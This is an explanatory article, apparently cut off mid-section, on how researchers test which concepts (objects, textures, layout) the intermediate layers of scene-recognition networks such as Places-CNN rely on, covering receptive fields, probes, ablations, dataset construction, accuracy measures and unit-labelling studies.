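# Which concepts the intermediate layers of scene-recognition networks rely on

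## What is a scene-recognition network, and what would it mean for a layer to rely on a concept?

A scene-recognition network, or scene classifier, is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of kinds of place, such as bedroom, ski resort, street or art gallery. It is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled photographs. Each label names only the kind of place. After training on thousands of photographs labelled "bedroom", a network can often recognise a bedroom it has never processed before, even though no label identified a bed.

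The intermediate layers of a scene-recognition network lie between the input pixels and the network's answer. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to find out whether anything in those layers corresponds to beds, lamps, snow or brick, and whether the network's answers depend on it. Most of this work studies convolutional networks trained on Places, a family of large datasets of scene photographs.

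### From photograph to class scores

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) studied Places-CNN, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 205 kinds of place. It is small by current standards, so it is easy to follow one photograph of a bedroom through the whole network.

The photograph enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, roughly 225 pixels on a side. The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a small block of weights. The network lays it over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and records the sum. It then shifts the filter along and repeats the sum until it has covered the whole image. In symbols, and leaving aside shifts of more than one pixel, a filter $K$ with constant $b$ turns an input $X$ into

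$$Z(u,v) = \sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} K(c,i,j)\,X(c,u+i,v+j) + b,$$

where $c$ runs over the input's channels (at first, the three colours) and $i$ and $j$ run over the height and width of the filter.

*Convolutions for Images*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, side by side, and the image is a black band on a white background. The output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 throughout, because this filter detects only vertical edges. In the bedroom photograph, it would mark the side of a wardrobe against a pale wall but miss the top of the mattress. Training can also produce this filter. Starting from random weights and given only the input and the desired output, the textbook's training procedure reaches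 weights very close to 1 and −1 within ten rounds.

After each convolution, the network sets negative values to zero. The result is the filter's activation map, a grid of values, here 55 by 55, that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Each such channel of a convolutional layer is a unit, so the first layer has 96 units and produces 96 activation maps. A filter has the same weights at every position, so a bed on the left of the picture and a bed on the right produce much the same response in different parts of the map. Because the map preserves location, a researcher can lay it over the photograph and check what the photograph shows where the filter responded strongly.

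Pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The second convolutional layer works like the first, except that each of its filters spans many of the earlier maps and can respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier units detected. Places-CNN has five convolutional layers, with pooling after the first, second and fifth.

| Layer | Units | Size of each activation map | Receptive field, pixels across |
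|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | single value | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | single value | whole image |

The last column gives the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one value in an activation map. It grows with depth, and Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a simple chain of $L$ layers:

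$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big),$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling block in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the number of positions by which layer $i$ shifts it each time. The first filters of Places-CNN are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, and the pooling blocks after them are 3 wide, so the receptive field at pool1 is 1 + 10 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels. A patch that size might hold the corner of a pillow. At pool5 the receptive field takes in most of the room.

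The network then joins the 256 small maps of pool5 into one list of 9,216 numbers and passes it to the fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7. Each unit in these layers is a single neuron that computes a weighted sum over everything in the previous layer. It outputs one number instead of a map, so its output has no location in the image. A final layer computes 205 more weighted sums, one score for each kind of place, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's prediction is the kind of place with the highest probability, such as "bedroom".

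Vision transformers are a newer design now used alongside convolutional networks. According to earlier measurements described in *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026), the area of the image that a layer draws on grows gradually from layer to layer in convolutional networks, while the lower layers of vision transformers already take in a substantial amount of information from the whole image. A finding about local units in one design may therefore not hold for the other.

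### Concepts, and why scenes suit the question

A concept here is any property that people can name and recognise in images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) covers objects, parts of objects, whole scenes, materials, textures and colours. These categories overlap, so a single black pixel on a cat's front leg in the paper's annotated images counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". The bed in the photograph is also a stretch of fabric and a large pale shape, and a unit that responds to it could be responding to any of the three.

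Some of the features a network uses may have no name. In a review of the evidence, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher Timo Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which predicts "sweater" well although people don't rely on it to recognize sweaters. A search that starts from a list of words will not find such features.

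Scenes are a better place to look for nameable concepts than single objects are. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody knows in advance which parts of an object are useful. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth, but these parts sit in such a fixed arrangement that a network could divide the face in many other ways and recognise it equally well. A bedroom divides more naturally, into a bed, a side table, a lamp, a cabinet, walls, floor and ceiling. These can stand almost anywhere in relation to one another, and many of them also appear in other kinds of room. The training labels name only the scene, so a unit that responds to beds must have learned to do so because it helped distinguish scenes, or as a by-product of that training.

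A network could also recognise a bedroom by the texture of bedding and carpet, by a typical range of colours, or by overall layout (a broad horizontal surface low in the frame, with walls behind it), without ever singling out a bed. Computer-vision researchers built scene classifiers on texture and on layout before convolutional networks became dominant, so these alternatives are plausible.

Zhou and colleagues tested which parts of a photograph Places-CNN needs to recognise a scene. They took images that the network classified correctly and in which people had outlined every object. They removed one segment at a time, always the one whose absence lowered the correct scene's score least, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. This is good evidence that the region occupied by the bed matters to the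 answer "bedroom". But removing a bed also removes its fabric, its colour and its share of the layout, so the network may be relying on those cues instead. The experiment also does not show where in the network the bed's contribution is computed.

Heat maps have a similar limitation. A saliency map colours each pixel according to how steeply the class score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Grad-CAM, another common method, adds up the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, giving more weight to the maps that the class score is most sensitive to. As Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, such methods show which parts of an image affect a network's output but not what the network detects there. Either method might highlight the bed, and the highlighting would be the same whether the network had detected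 a bed, a pillow or a patch of white cotton.

People can also struggle to read these maps correctly. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues (2017) used photographs with captions written into them and separately estimated how much the picture and the caption mattered to each network. They then showed people the saliency maps and asked whether the picture or the caption mattered more. People answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

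### Decodable, selective, relied on

Connecting a concept with a layer therefore requires examining the layer itself. If one of the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer (the "bed unit") seems to respond to beds, people might say that the layer "represents" beds or "knows about" them. They could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest is that the concept is decodable from the layer: given only the layer's activations, one can work out whether the photograph contains a bed. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the activations while leaving the network alone. A linear probe computes

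$$p(\text{bed}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b),$$

where $a$ is the list of the layer's activations, $w$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The evidence needed is accuracy on images that neither the network nor the probe trained on. Those images should include beds outside bedrooms and bedrooms with no bed in view, since a probe that merely recognises bedrooms will otherwise pass for one that recognises beds.

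A concept can be decodable from a layer that doesn't rely on it. Each layer computes its values from the layer before, so anything a probe can extract from a late layer, a sufficiently powerful probe could extract from an earlier layer or even from the pixels. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Objects may be decodable from the retina's signals, but that doesn't show that the retina recognises objects. Using a linear probe helps, because its success shows that the information is in a form that the next layer, which is also built from weighted sums, could readily pick up. Even then, the network may not use it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) argues that in both brains and machines, an internal state can carry task-relevant information that is easy to read out and still have no effect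 on what the system does.

A stronger claim is that a unit responds to the concept selectively, so the bed unit should be active where there are beds and inactive where there are none. Testing this means measuring, over a large and varied set of images, how often the unit is active when a bed is present and how often it is active when there is no bed. Looking only at the photographs that activate the unit most could miss that it responds almost as strongly to sofas, or that it never responds to bunk beds. The unit's activation map also shows whether the active region falls on the bed or on the lamp beside it.

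A concept can be decodable from a layer that has no selective unit for it. For example, one unit might respond to beds and cars, and another to beds and swimming pools. Neither is a bed detector, but their sum is high for beds and only middling for a car or a pool alone, so a linear probe can easily detect beds, except that it would mistake an image with both a car and a pool for one with a bed. A weighted combination of units that tracks a concept is called a concept direction. Directions, like units, can be more or less selective.

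"Relies on" here means that the network's answer depends on the concept, which neither kind of evidence settles. Freiesleben says that a part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions: it is active when the concept is present, and removing or altering it takes away the concept's role in the prediction. Testing the second condition for the bed unit requires an intervention, such as forcing the unit to output zero (ablation) and seeing whether the network gets worse at recognising bedrooms. The loss in accuracy should be larger than when some other unit is silenced, and larger for bedrooms than for, say, coastlines. The unit must still be selective, because if it also responds to curtains, a drop in accuracy on bedrooms shows that the network relies on the unit but not whether it was the response to beds or to curtains that mattered. A small drop is also ambiguous, because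 other units may detect beds and make up for the missing one.

Bau and colleagues (2020) altered a photograph of a ski resort so slightly that people could not see the change, but the network now classified it as a bedroom. Detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees had become less active, while detectors for beds, heads and sofas had become more active in places where there were none. This is what one would expect if the answer depends on those units, but the altered pixels affected every unit in the network, so the case cannot isolate the contribution of any one of them.

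A probe's accuracy at reading a concept from a layer does not measure how much the network relies on that concept. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports tests on vision transformers that count objects. These networks divide an image into patches and keep a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. In the middle layers, the tokens for patches containing objects influenced the network's answer, although a linear probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the last layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the tokens for object patches, but those tokens had no influence on the answer. The networks were counting objects, not classifying scenes, so the result does not show how often this mismatch occurs with concepts such as beds in bedroom recognition.

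## How are scene classifiers tested on images they have not seen?

A scene classifier has millions of weights, enough to memorise many of its training photographs, so high accuracy on those photographs is weak evidence that it can recognise a new bedroom. Researchers therefore divide a labelled dataset into three parts before training begins. They fit the network's weights to the training set, compare versions of the network on the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set. The validation and test images are called held-out images because training never adjusts the weights to fit them.

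### Where the photographs and labels come from

The main scene datasets originated from a list of words. For *SUN Database*, Xiao, Ehinger and colleagues (2014) went through 70,000 English words for concrete things and kept those that name somewhere a person can be. After merging synonyms and separating places that look different, such as the inside and outside of a church, they had 908 classes. They collected colour photographs from web search engines and removed duplicates, and nine people discarded images that did not fit the definition of their class. This left 131,072 images, spread very unevenly across the classes, with many living rooms and few airlocks. Tests usually use SUN397, the 397 classes with at least 100 images each. The standard procedure trains on 50 images per class and tests on 50 others.

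Fifty photographs per class are too few to train a large network from scratch, but Places has far more images for nearly the same list of classes. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2018), in *Places*, combined each class name with 696 adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny", and entered the resulting phrases into three image search engines, which returned about 60 million images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then judged whether each image showed, say, a cliff. The default answer was no in the first round and yes in the second, which covered only the images that had passed the first. The researchers mixed 60 images with known labels into each batch of 750 and kept a batch only if the worker judged at least 90% of those 60 correctly.

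These two rounds produced about 7 million labelled images. To find more for the smaller classes, the researchers trained AlexNet, a convolutional network of nearly the same design as Places-CNN, and ran it on the remaining 53 million images. Workers checked the images that AlexNet had classified with a confidence above 0.8, which added about 3 million to the dataset. This step probably biases Places towards photographs that such networks already classify easily. Finally, the researchers merged 46 pairs of near-synonyms. For another 53 pairs of classes that workers had confused, such as canyon and mountain, they had workers assign each image to one of the two classes or reject both. The finished database holds 10,624,928 images in 434 classes.

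Most experiments use a subset of the data. *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2014) defined Places205 from an earlier version of the data, and Places365 followed in 2016.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN397 | 397 | 50 per class | – | 50 per class |
| Places205 | 205 | 2,448,873 | 100 per class | 200 per class |
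| Places365-Standard | 365 | 1,803,460 | 100 per class | 900 per class |
| ADE20K, as a scene set | 1,055 | 20,210 | 2,000 in total | – |

ADE20K is mainly a dataset for locating objects, and people have outlined the objects in every image. Each image also has a scene label, so López-Cifuentes, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2019) used it to test scene classifiers in *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition*.

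Published papers give different sizes for the Places365 validation set. The 2018 dataset paper gives 50 images per class, but the released set contains 36,500 images, which is 100 for each of the 365 classes. Bau and colleagues also count 100 per class. The online catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, gives 50 per class in its description of the dataset but 36,500 images in its list of files. The figure of 50 may come from a forerunner of Places365, a 2015 competition set with 401 classes and about 20,000 validation images (ImageNet, 2015). Some sources give 200 per class, which matches the test set of Places205.

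Places-CNN, the small network from the previous section, learned from the Places205 training set, and its published accuracy comes from the test set. The later experiments by Bau and colleagues on a larger network use the 36,500 validation images of Places365. Validation scores are common for Places365 because the test labels are not public, according to torchvision's documentation page *places365 dataset*. But researchers who keep adjusting their networks to do well on the validation set gradually tune them to those images. The early networks show no sign of this. VGG-16, for example, scored 55.24% on the validation set and 55.19% on the test set.

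### How to count correct answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose highest-scoring class is the labelled one. Top-5 accuracy is more lenient and accepts an answer if the label is among the five highest-scoring classes. For $N$ test images, where $y_n$ is the label of image $x_n$ and $T_k(x_n)$ is the set of its $k$ highest-scoring classes,

$$\text{Top-}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,y_n \in T_k(x_n)\,\big],$$

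where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. With 365 equally common classes, random guessing gives a top-1 accuracy of 0.27% and a top-5 accuracy of 1.4%.

Some experiments need a score for one class alone, for example to find out whether silencing a unit harms the recognition of ski resorts in particular. Counting correct answers to the question "ski resort or not?" would be misleading. Only 100 of the 36,500 validation images carry that label, so a network that always answered "not" would score 99.7%. Balanced single-class accuracy gives the two sides equal weight:

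$$B_c = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{images of class } c \text{ assigned to } c}{\text{images of class } c} + \frac{\text{other images not assigned to } c}{\text{other images}}\right).$$

The network that always answers "not" now gets 0% on the first term and 100% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

Bau and colleagues studied VGG-16, a convolutional network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. They report a top-1 accuracy of 53.3% over all 365 classes and a balanced accuracy of 81.4% on "ski resort". The same set of predictions can produce both figures. Suppose, with counts invented to fit, that the network recognises 63 of the 100 ski resorts and wrongly gives that label to 73 of the other 36,400 photographs. Then

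$$B_{\text{ski resort}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{63}{100} + \frac{36{,}327}{36{,}400}\right) \approx \frac{0.630 + 0.998}{2} = 0.814.$$

The second term is nearly always close to 1, because a network with 365 possible answers seldom gives any particular wrong one. Averaged over all classes, it equals $1 - (1 - 0.533)/364$, or about 0.999, so a top-1 accuracy of 53.3% corresponds to an average balanced accuracy of 76.6%. Ski resorts, at 81.4%, are a little easier for this network than a typical class, by about 5 points. Comparing 81.4% directly with 53.3% would overstate the gap as 28 points.

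Because the first term carries half the weight, a drop of 10 points in balanced accuracy usually means that the network recognises about 20 fewer of every 100 ski resort images. Single-class scores are noisy. If the network recognises 63 of 100 images, the standard error of that percentage is $\sqrt{0.63 \times 0.37/100}$, or about 5 points, which becomes about 2.4 points in balanced accuracy. The top-1 accuracy over all 36,500 images has a standard error of only about 0.3 points. Small differences between classes, or small changes in a class's score after an ablation, may therefore be due to chance.

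Top-1 accuracy can also mislead when some classes have many more test images than others. ADE20K has fewer than two validation images per scene class on average, and many of them belong to a few classes. López-Cifuentes and colleagues therefore also computed mean class accuracy, which is the average of the top-1 accuracies for each class. ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, reached a top-1 accuracy of 56.9% on ADE20K but a mean class accuracy of 20.8%, because it did much better on common classes than on rare ones. The two measures are identical for Places365, which has the same number of validation images in every class.

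### Early scores, and why they are far below 100%

The table gives results for the generation of networks whose units researchers have examined most closely.

| Network | Held-out images | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places-CNN (2014) | Places205 test | 50.0% | 81.1% |
| VGG-16 | Places205 test | 58.9% | 87.7% |
| Best leaderboard entry, October 2016 | Places205 test | 64.1% | 90.7% |
| AlexNet | Places365 validation | 53.2% | 82.9% |
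| VGG-16 | Places365 validation | 55.2% | 84.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Places365 validation | 54.7% | 85.1% |

VGG-16 scores 55.2% here and 53.3% in the experiments by Bau and colleagues. The testing method probably explains the difference, since the higher figure comes from averaging the network's class scores over ten crops of each image. Adding layers brought little improvement. According to López-Cifuentes and colleagues, DenseNet-161 is twenty times deeper than AlexNet but reached only 56.1% on Places365. Additional training data may have helped more than additional layers. The winner of a 2016 competition, which allowed 8 million training images from the same 365 classes, had a top-5 accuracy of 91.0%.

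These older scores do not indicate what the best systems can do in 2026. Many of those systems are vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. A researcher can test one without further training by giving it the names of the scene classes and taking the name it matches most closely to the photograph. The result is harder to interpret because a photograph held out from Places-CNN's training may have been used to train the vision-language model. The SUN and Places photographs came from the open web, which is also a major source of training images for vision-language models.

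The early scores are so low partly because the classes overlap. Places365 has separate classes for "drugstore" and "pharmacy". For one photograph labeled "drugstore", VGG-16 gave 29% to "supermarket", 25% to "hardware store", 12% to "drugstore" and 5% to "pharmacy". Top-1 accuracy counts this as an error, and would have even if "pharmacy" had come first.

Many photographs also fit several labels. Zhou and colleagues describe images that contain parts of more than one scene, and others in which people are doing something unusual for the place. A photograph of people camping in a junkyard was labelled "junkyard", but the network's top prediction was "campsite". The researchers conclude that top-1 accuracy may be ill-defined for many scene classes, and they prefer top-5. The labelling procedure adds to the problem because workers in the first rounds decided whether a given label fitted an image,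 not whether another label would fit better. A photograph found by searching for "bedroom" can keep that label even if it shows a hotel room.

Some labels are wrong. The second round of checking rejected 25.4% of the images that had passed the first. A trial of a third round changed few labels, so the first two rounds had probably removed most of the obvious errors. However, a worker could misjudge one control image in ten and still have a batch accepted.

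People do not always agree with the labels either. Xiao and colleagues asked workers to classify 20 photographs from each of the 397 SUN classes. The workers used a menu that went from broad groups, such as "indoor", to specific classes, each with an example picture. On average, they chose the labelled class 58.6% of the time. Some had clearly made no effort, so the researchers also looked at 13 reliable workers, who had done just over half of the tasks and scored 68.5%. One of the people who had built the dataset scored 70.6% and picked the correct broad group 97.5% of the time, which suggests that most of the errors were confusions between similar places.

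Agreement varied greatly between classes. The reliable workers identified every bedroom and bathroom correctly, but lecture slides from Georgia Tech report that people recognised none of the bayous (slow, marshy waterways) and called 67% of them rivers.

Networks can score higher than people because training can teach them the conventions of a dataset, while the workers had only one example picture per class and their prior knowledge. Even the older, hand-designed methods that Xiao and colleagues tested did better than people on some classes, including pairs with similar meanings but different appearances, such as sandbar and beach. Overall, the best combination of those methods reached 37.5% on SUN397, well below people. A linear classifier trained on the activations of a late layer of VGG-16 reached 63.2% with 50 training images per class, about 5 points below the reliable workers.

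### Photographs from other sources

Held-out images normally come from the same searches and labelling process as the training images, so they show how well a network handles more photographs of the same sort. Its accuracy can change considerably when the photographs come from elsewhere. Places-CNN scored 50.0% on the Places205 test set and 66.2% on SUN photographs of the same 205 classes, although it had not trained on SUN. The researchers had removed duplicates between the two datasets, so shared images are unlikely to explain the higher score.

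The SUN photographs may be easier to classify. Zhou and colleagues showed people pairs of images from SUN, Places and ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs labelled mainly by object. Both images in a pair belonged to the same scene class, and people chose the pair whose images looked most alike. They chose a SUN pair 50% of the time, an ImageNet pair 33% and a Places pair 17%. SUN photographs therefore tend to be more typical of their class and to vary less.

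The same researchers trained classifiers on each of the three datasets and tested them on all three, using the 88 scene classes that the datasets share. Each classifier was linear and took its input from a network trained on ImageNet, so the classifiers differed only in the scene photographs used to train them.

| Training photographs | Accuracy on SUN | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on Places |
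|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 63.3% | 49.2% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet | 62.8% | 65.6% | 44.6% |
| Places | 69.5% | 60.3% | 54.2% |

The classifier trained on SUN lost 26 points when the test photographs came from Places. These figures use all the available training images, which favours Places because it is the largest dataset. When the classifiers were trained on equal numbers of images, the one trained on photographs from the same source as the test set performed best on every test set.

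A test on users' photographs supports the same conclusion. Between October 2014 and May 2016, visitors to a public website uploaded their own pictures and could say whether any of the network's five suggestions was right. Across 9,925 responses, top-5 accuracy was about 72%, compared with 81.1% on the Places205 test set. This evidence is less reliable because visitors chose which photographs to upload and whether to respond, and many of the pictures did not show places.

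The geographic range of the images also limits these tests. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that SUN reflects a US and English-speaking view of scenes, because they built it from English words. Places reused SUN's list of classes and added English adjectives to the searches. If English-language searches rarely return kitchens from some part of the world, those kitchens will be equally rare in the training and test sets. A network could fail on most of them with almost no effect on its score.

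### What accuracy leaves open

A network's accuracy does not show whether it relies on objects, textures or layout. Bau and colleagues note that networks that perform well can differ in their sensitivity to shapes and textures. Such differences are hard to detect with scene datasets because many cues occur together. In the SUN images with outlined objects, every image that contains a bathtub shows a bathroom, so a network could do well on these images by detecting either bathtubs or bathroom tiles.

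Networks can classify scenes from very different cues. López-Cifuentes and colleagues trained one network on the photographs in ADE20K and another on maps that gave the probable kind of object or surface at each pixel, out of 150, with no colour or texture. The first network had a top-1 accuracy of 56.9% and the second 50.4%, so a network can come within 7 points of an ordinary scene classifier using only the identity, shape and position of objects. A system that combined both kinds of input reached 62.6%, which suggests that each held information the other lacked. These scores don't measure how much the network trained on photographs relied on objects.

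To find out which concepts a scene classifier relies on, researchers examine its units with a probing dataset, which can differ from the images used to score the classifier. Images for scoring must have scene labels and be new to the network. A probing dataset needs a wide variety of concepts and usually annotations showing where each one appears, but it need not match the network's classes. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues examined Places-CNN with 100,000 ImageNet test images and all 108,754 images of SUN397. For each unit, they ranked the images by how strongly the unit responded and averaged the top 100 into a single picture. Many of the ImageNet images show a single object and fit none of the 205 scene classes, but researchers can still use them to find what activates a unit. *Network Dissection* uses Broden, a collection of images annotated with concepts.

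Bau and colleagues used the 36,500 Places365 validation images both to name units and to test the effects of ablating them. These images have no outlined objects, so a separate network marked the concepts in them. For the ablations, the researchers ranked the units by their effect on training images and then measured the damage on validation images. This prevented them from selecting units that seemed important only because of chance patterns in the images used for scoring. They named each unit after the concept, out of 1,825, that best matched it on the validation images. An independent check of the names therefore needs different images, even though the validation images were new to the network.

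## Do units learn to detect objects when only scenes are labelled?

Zhou and colleagues found that many units in Places-CNN, a network trained only on scene labels, learned to respond to objects. By their count, 141 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer detect objects. Later researchers found somewhat fewer in the same layer, and some dispute whether "detector" is the right word for them.

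The study compares Places-CNN with ImageNet-CNN, which was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects and animals. The two networks have the same architecture, so the main differences between their units should come from the training photographs and labels.

The researchers first ran a set of images, about half from ImageNet and half from SUN, through both networks and selected the 100 that activated each layer most. At pool2, ImageNet images made up 55% of the top 100 for ImageNet-CNN and 47% for Places-CNN, close to their share of the full set. At fc7, the figures were 78% and 24%. The early layers of the two networks therefore respond to much the same pictures, and the researchers saw a marked difference only from conv4 onwards. Even so, a linear classifier trained on ImageNet-CNN's activations reached 40.8% accuracy on the Places205 test set, against 50.0%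 for Places-CNN, so much of what a network learns from objects also helps with scenes.

### Removing segments until the answer changes

The bedroom experiment described earlier was one of two versions of a test that removed segments from a photograph until Places-CNN got the scene wrong. What remained of the photograph is called its minimal image. In the first version, a program divided each photograph into regions, and the minimal images often contained recognisable objects, such as the paintings in an art gallery. The second version used the object outlines in SUN as segments, so the researchers could count the objects that remained in each kind of scene.

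| Scene | Objects that most often remained |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |

The procedure is greedy, so it never tries removing the segments in another order. Suppose the network could recognise a bedroom either from the bed alone or from the wardrobe, lamp and curtains together. Greedy removal would end with one of these sets and never test the other. The bed survived in 87% of cases, so the network usually needed it once most of the other segments were gone, but the network might still recognise many of the full photographs with only the bed missing.

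At least some images contain more than one set of regions that can each support a network's classification. In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for small sets of patches that kept a VGG network's confidence at 90% or more of its original value. Their widest search found at least two such sets with no patch in common for about 18% of images, and at least two that shared at most one patch for about 31%. Their reported averages, 1.87 and 4.51 sets per image, are higher than these percentages imply, so the exact frequency is uncertain. Their network classified objects, and scenes may offer more alternatives because they contain more separate things.

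### Measuring how much of the image a unit covers

Minimal images concern the whole network. To study single units, Zhou and colleagues first had to find which part of a photograph each unit responds to. The theoretical receptive field is a poor guide in later layers, where it can include a bed, a lamp and a window at once.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" measures each unit's receptive field using the images that activate the unit most. It covers a patch of each image, 11 pixels square, with random values, moves the patch across the whole image 3 pixels at a time, and records how much the unit's activation changes at each position. This takes about 5,000 copies of each image and produces a map of where covering the image affects the unit. The paper then centres each map on the position of the unit's strongest response and averages the maps for each unit.

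| Layer | Theoretical width, pixels | Measured width in Places-CNN | Measured width as share of theoretical |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 37% |

The widths for ImageNet-CNN are within two pixels of these. At pool5, the measured field covers about a third of the picture's width, which is enough for a lamp or a pillow but not for a bed that fills the frame. Field widths vary across units, with a spread of about 20 pixels around the average. Measuring with small patches may underestimate the field, because a unit that responds to a large, even surface may barely change when an 11-pixel patch of it is covered.

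Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why the measured field is so much smaller. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field can affect the unit through many routes, and pixels at the edge through few. In a row of pixels processed by two layers of filters, each 3 wide, the output depends on five pixels. The middle one reaches it by three routes and the outermost ones by a single route each. With more layers, influence falls off from the centre roughly along a bell curve. For $n$ layers of equally weighted filters of width $k$ that move one pixel at a time,

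$$\text{theoretical width} = n(k-1)+1, \qquad \text{standard deviation of influence} = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

The theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the effective field grows only with the square root of that number. With 20 layers of filters 3 pixels wide, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but about 95% of the influence comes from the central 15. Because Places-CNN has pooling and unequal weights, the formula does not predict its 72-pixel effective field, but it does explain why the gap between the theoretical and effective fields widens with depth.

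### Asking people what a unit's images have in common

With the measured fields, the researchers could mask each photograph so that only the region driving the unit remained visible. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the 60 masked images that activated a unit most, out of about 200,000, and set three tasks. The worker wrote down the theme of the images in any words they liked, marked the images that did not fit it, and placed the theme at one of six levels:

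- simple elements and colours, such as horizontal lines or blue
- materials and textures, such as wood
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
- object parts, such as a head or leg
- objects, such as a car or person
- scenes, such as a kitchen or corridor

Each set also contained three images to which the unit responded very negatively, and workers could submit their answers only if they had marked these as misfits. The unit's precision is then

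$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{images that fit the theme}}{60}.$$

A unit counted towards one of the six levels only if its precision was above 75%, meaning that at most 14 of its 60 images did not fit the theme workers had chosen for it. About 60% of the units in each layer passed. At pool5, a unit for legs had a precision of 96% and a unit for lamps 84%, while a unit for pool tables fell short at 70%. Workers chose the theme after looking at the images, so a unit could pass with a broad theme such as "furniture" when it would have failed with a narrower one.

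In both networks, units for simple elements and colours were most common in the early layers, while units for objects and scenes became more common in conv4 and pool5. Places-CNN had more object and scene units than ImageNet-CNN, even though only ImageNet-CNN was trained on object labels. ImageNet-CNN had more units for object parts, with the most around conv4. Parts such as muzzles and legs are more useful for telling many dog breeds apart than for telling a pasture from a street.

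*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) later checked the descriptions of Places-CNN's units. Three people had described each unit. The researchers kept the most common description, or the most confident one where the three disagreed, and asked other people whether it was valid. The table shows how many units had a valid description of each kind.

| Layer | Units | Valid description | Colour | Texture or material | Part | Object | Scene |
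|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 55 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 66 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 81 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| conv5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 31 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Units that detect objects make up 2% of the first layer and 45% of the last. These categories differ slightly from the original six levels because surfaces such as roads have no group of their own. In another round, raters who saw 15 images per unit accepted 91% of the descriptions for conv5, the highest share for any layer.

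The last convolutional layer therefore has 114 object units by this count and 141 by the original one. (Conv5 and pool5 contain the same units, before and after pooling.) The 75% rule may explain part of the difference. If about 60% of the layer's units met the 75% threshold, that is roughly 154 units across all six levels, so the 141 object units probably include some that fell below it.

In *Learning Sight from Sound*, Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017) made a third count, repeating the labelling with new workers and 200,000 frames from Flickr videos. They allowed only objects as themes and accepted a unit if at least 60% of its top 60 images showed the object. They found 117 object units in the network trained on Places. All three counts lie between 45% and 55% of the layer, which is good agreement for procedures that used different images and thresholds.

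Zhou and colleagues did not count 115 units, about half the layer, as object detectors. They suggest that these units may reflect incomplete learning, or may represent scenes by texture or by parts of objects. They say they cannot rule out that the network combines objects with other kinds of cue.

### Is "detector" the right word?

Workers saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly, so high precision does not show how many lamps a lamp unit misses or what else activates it less strongly.

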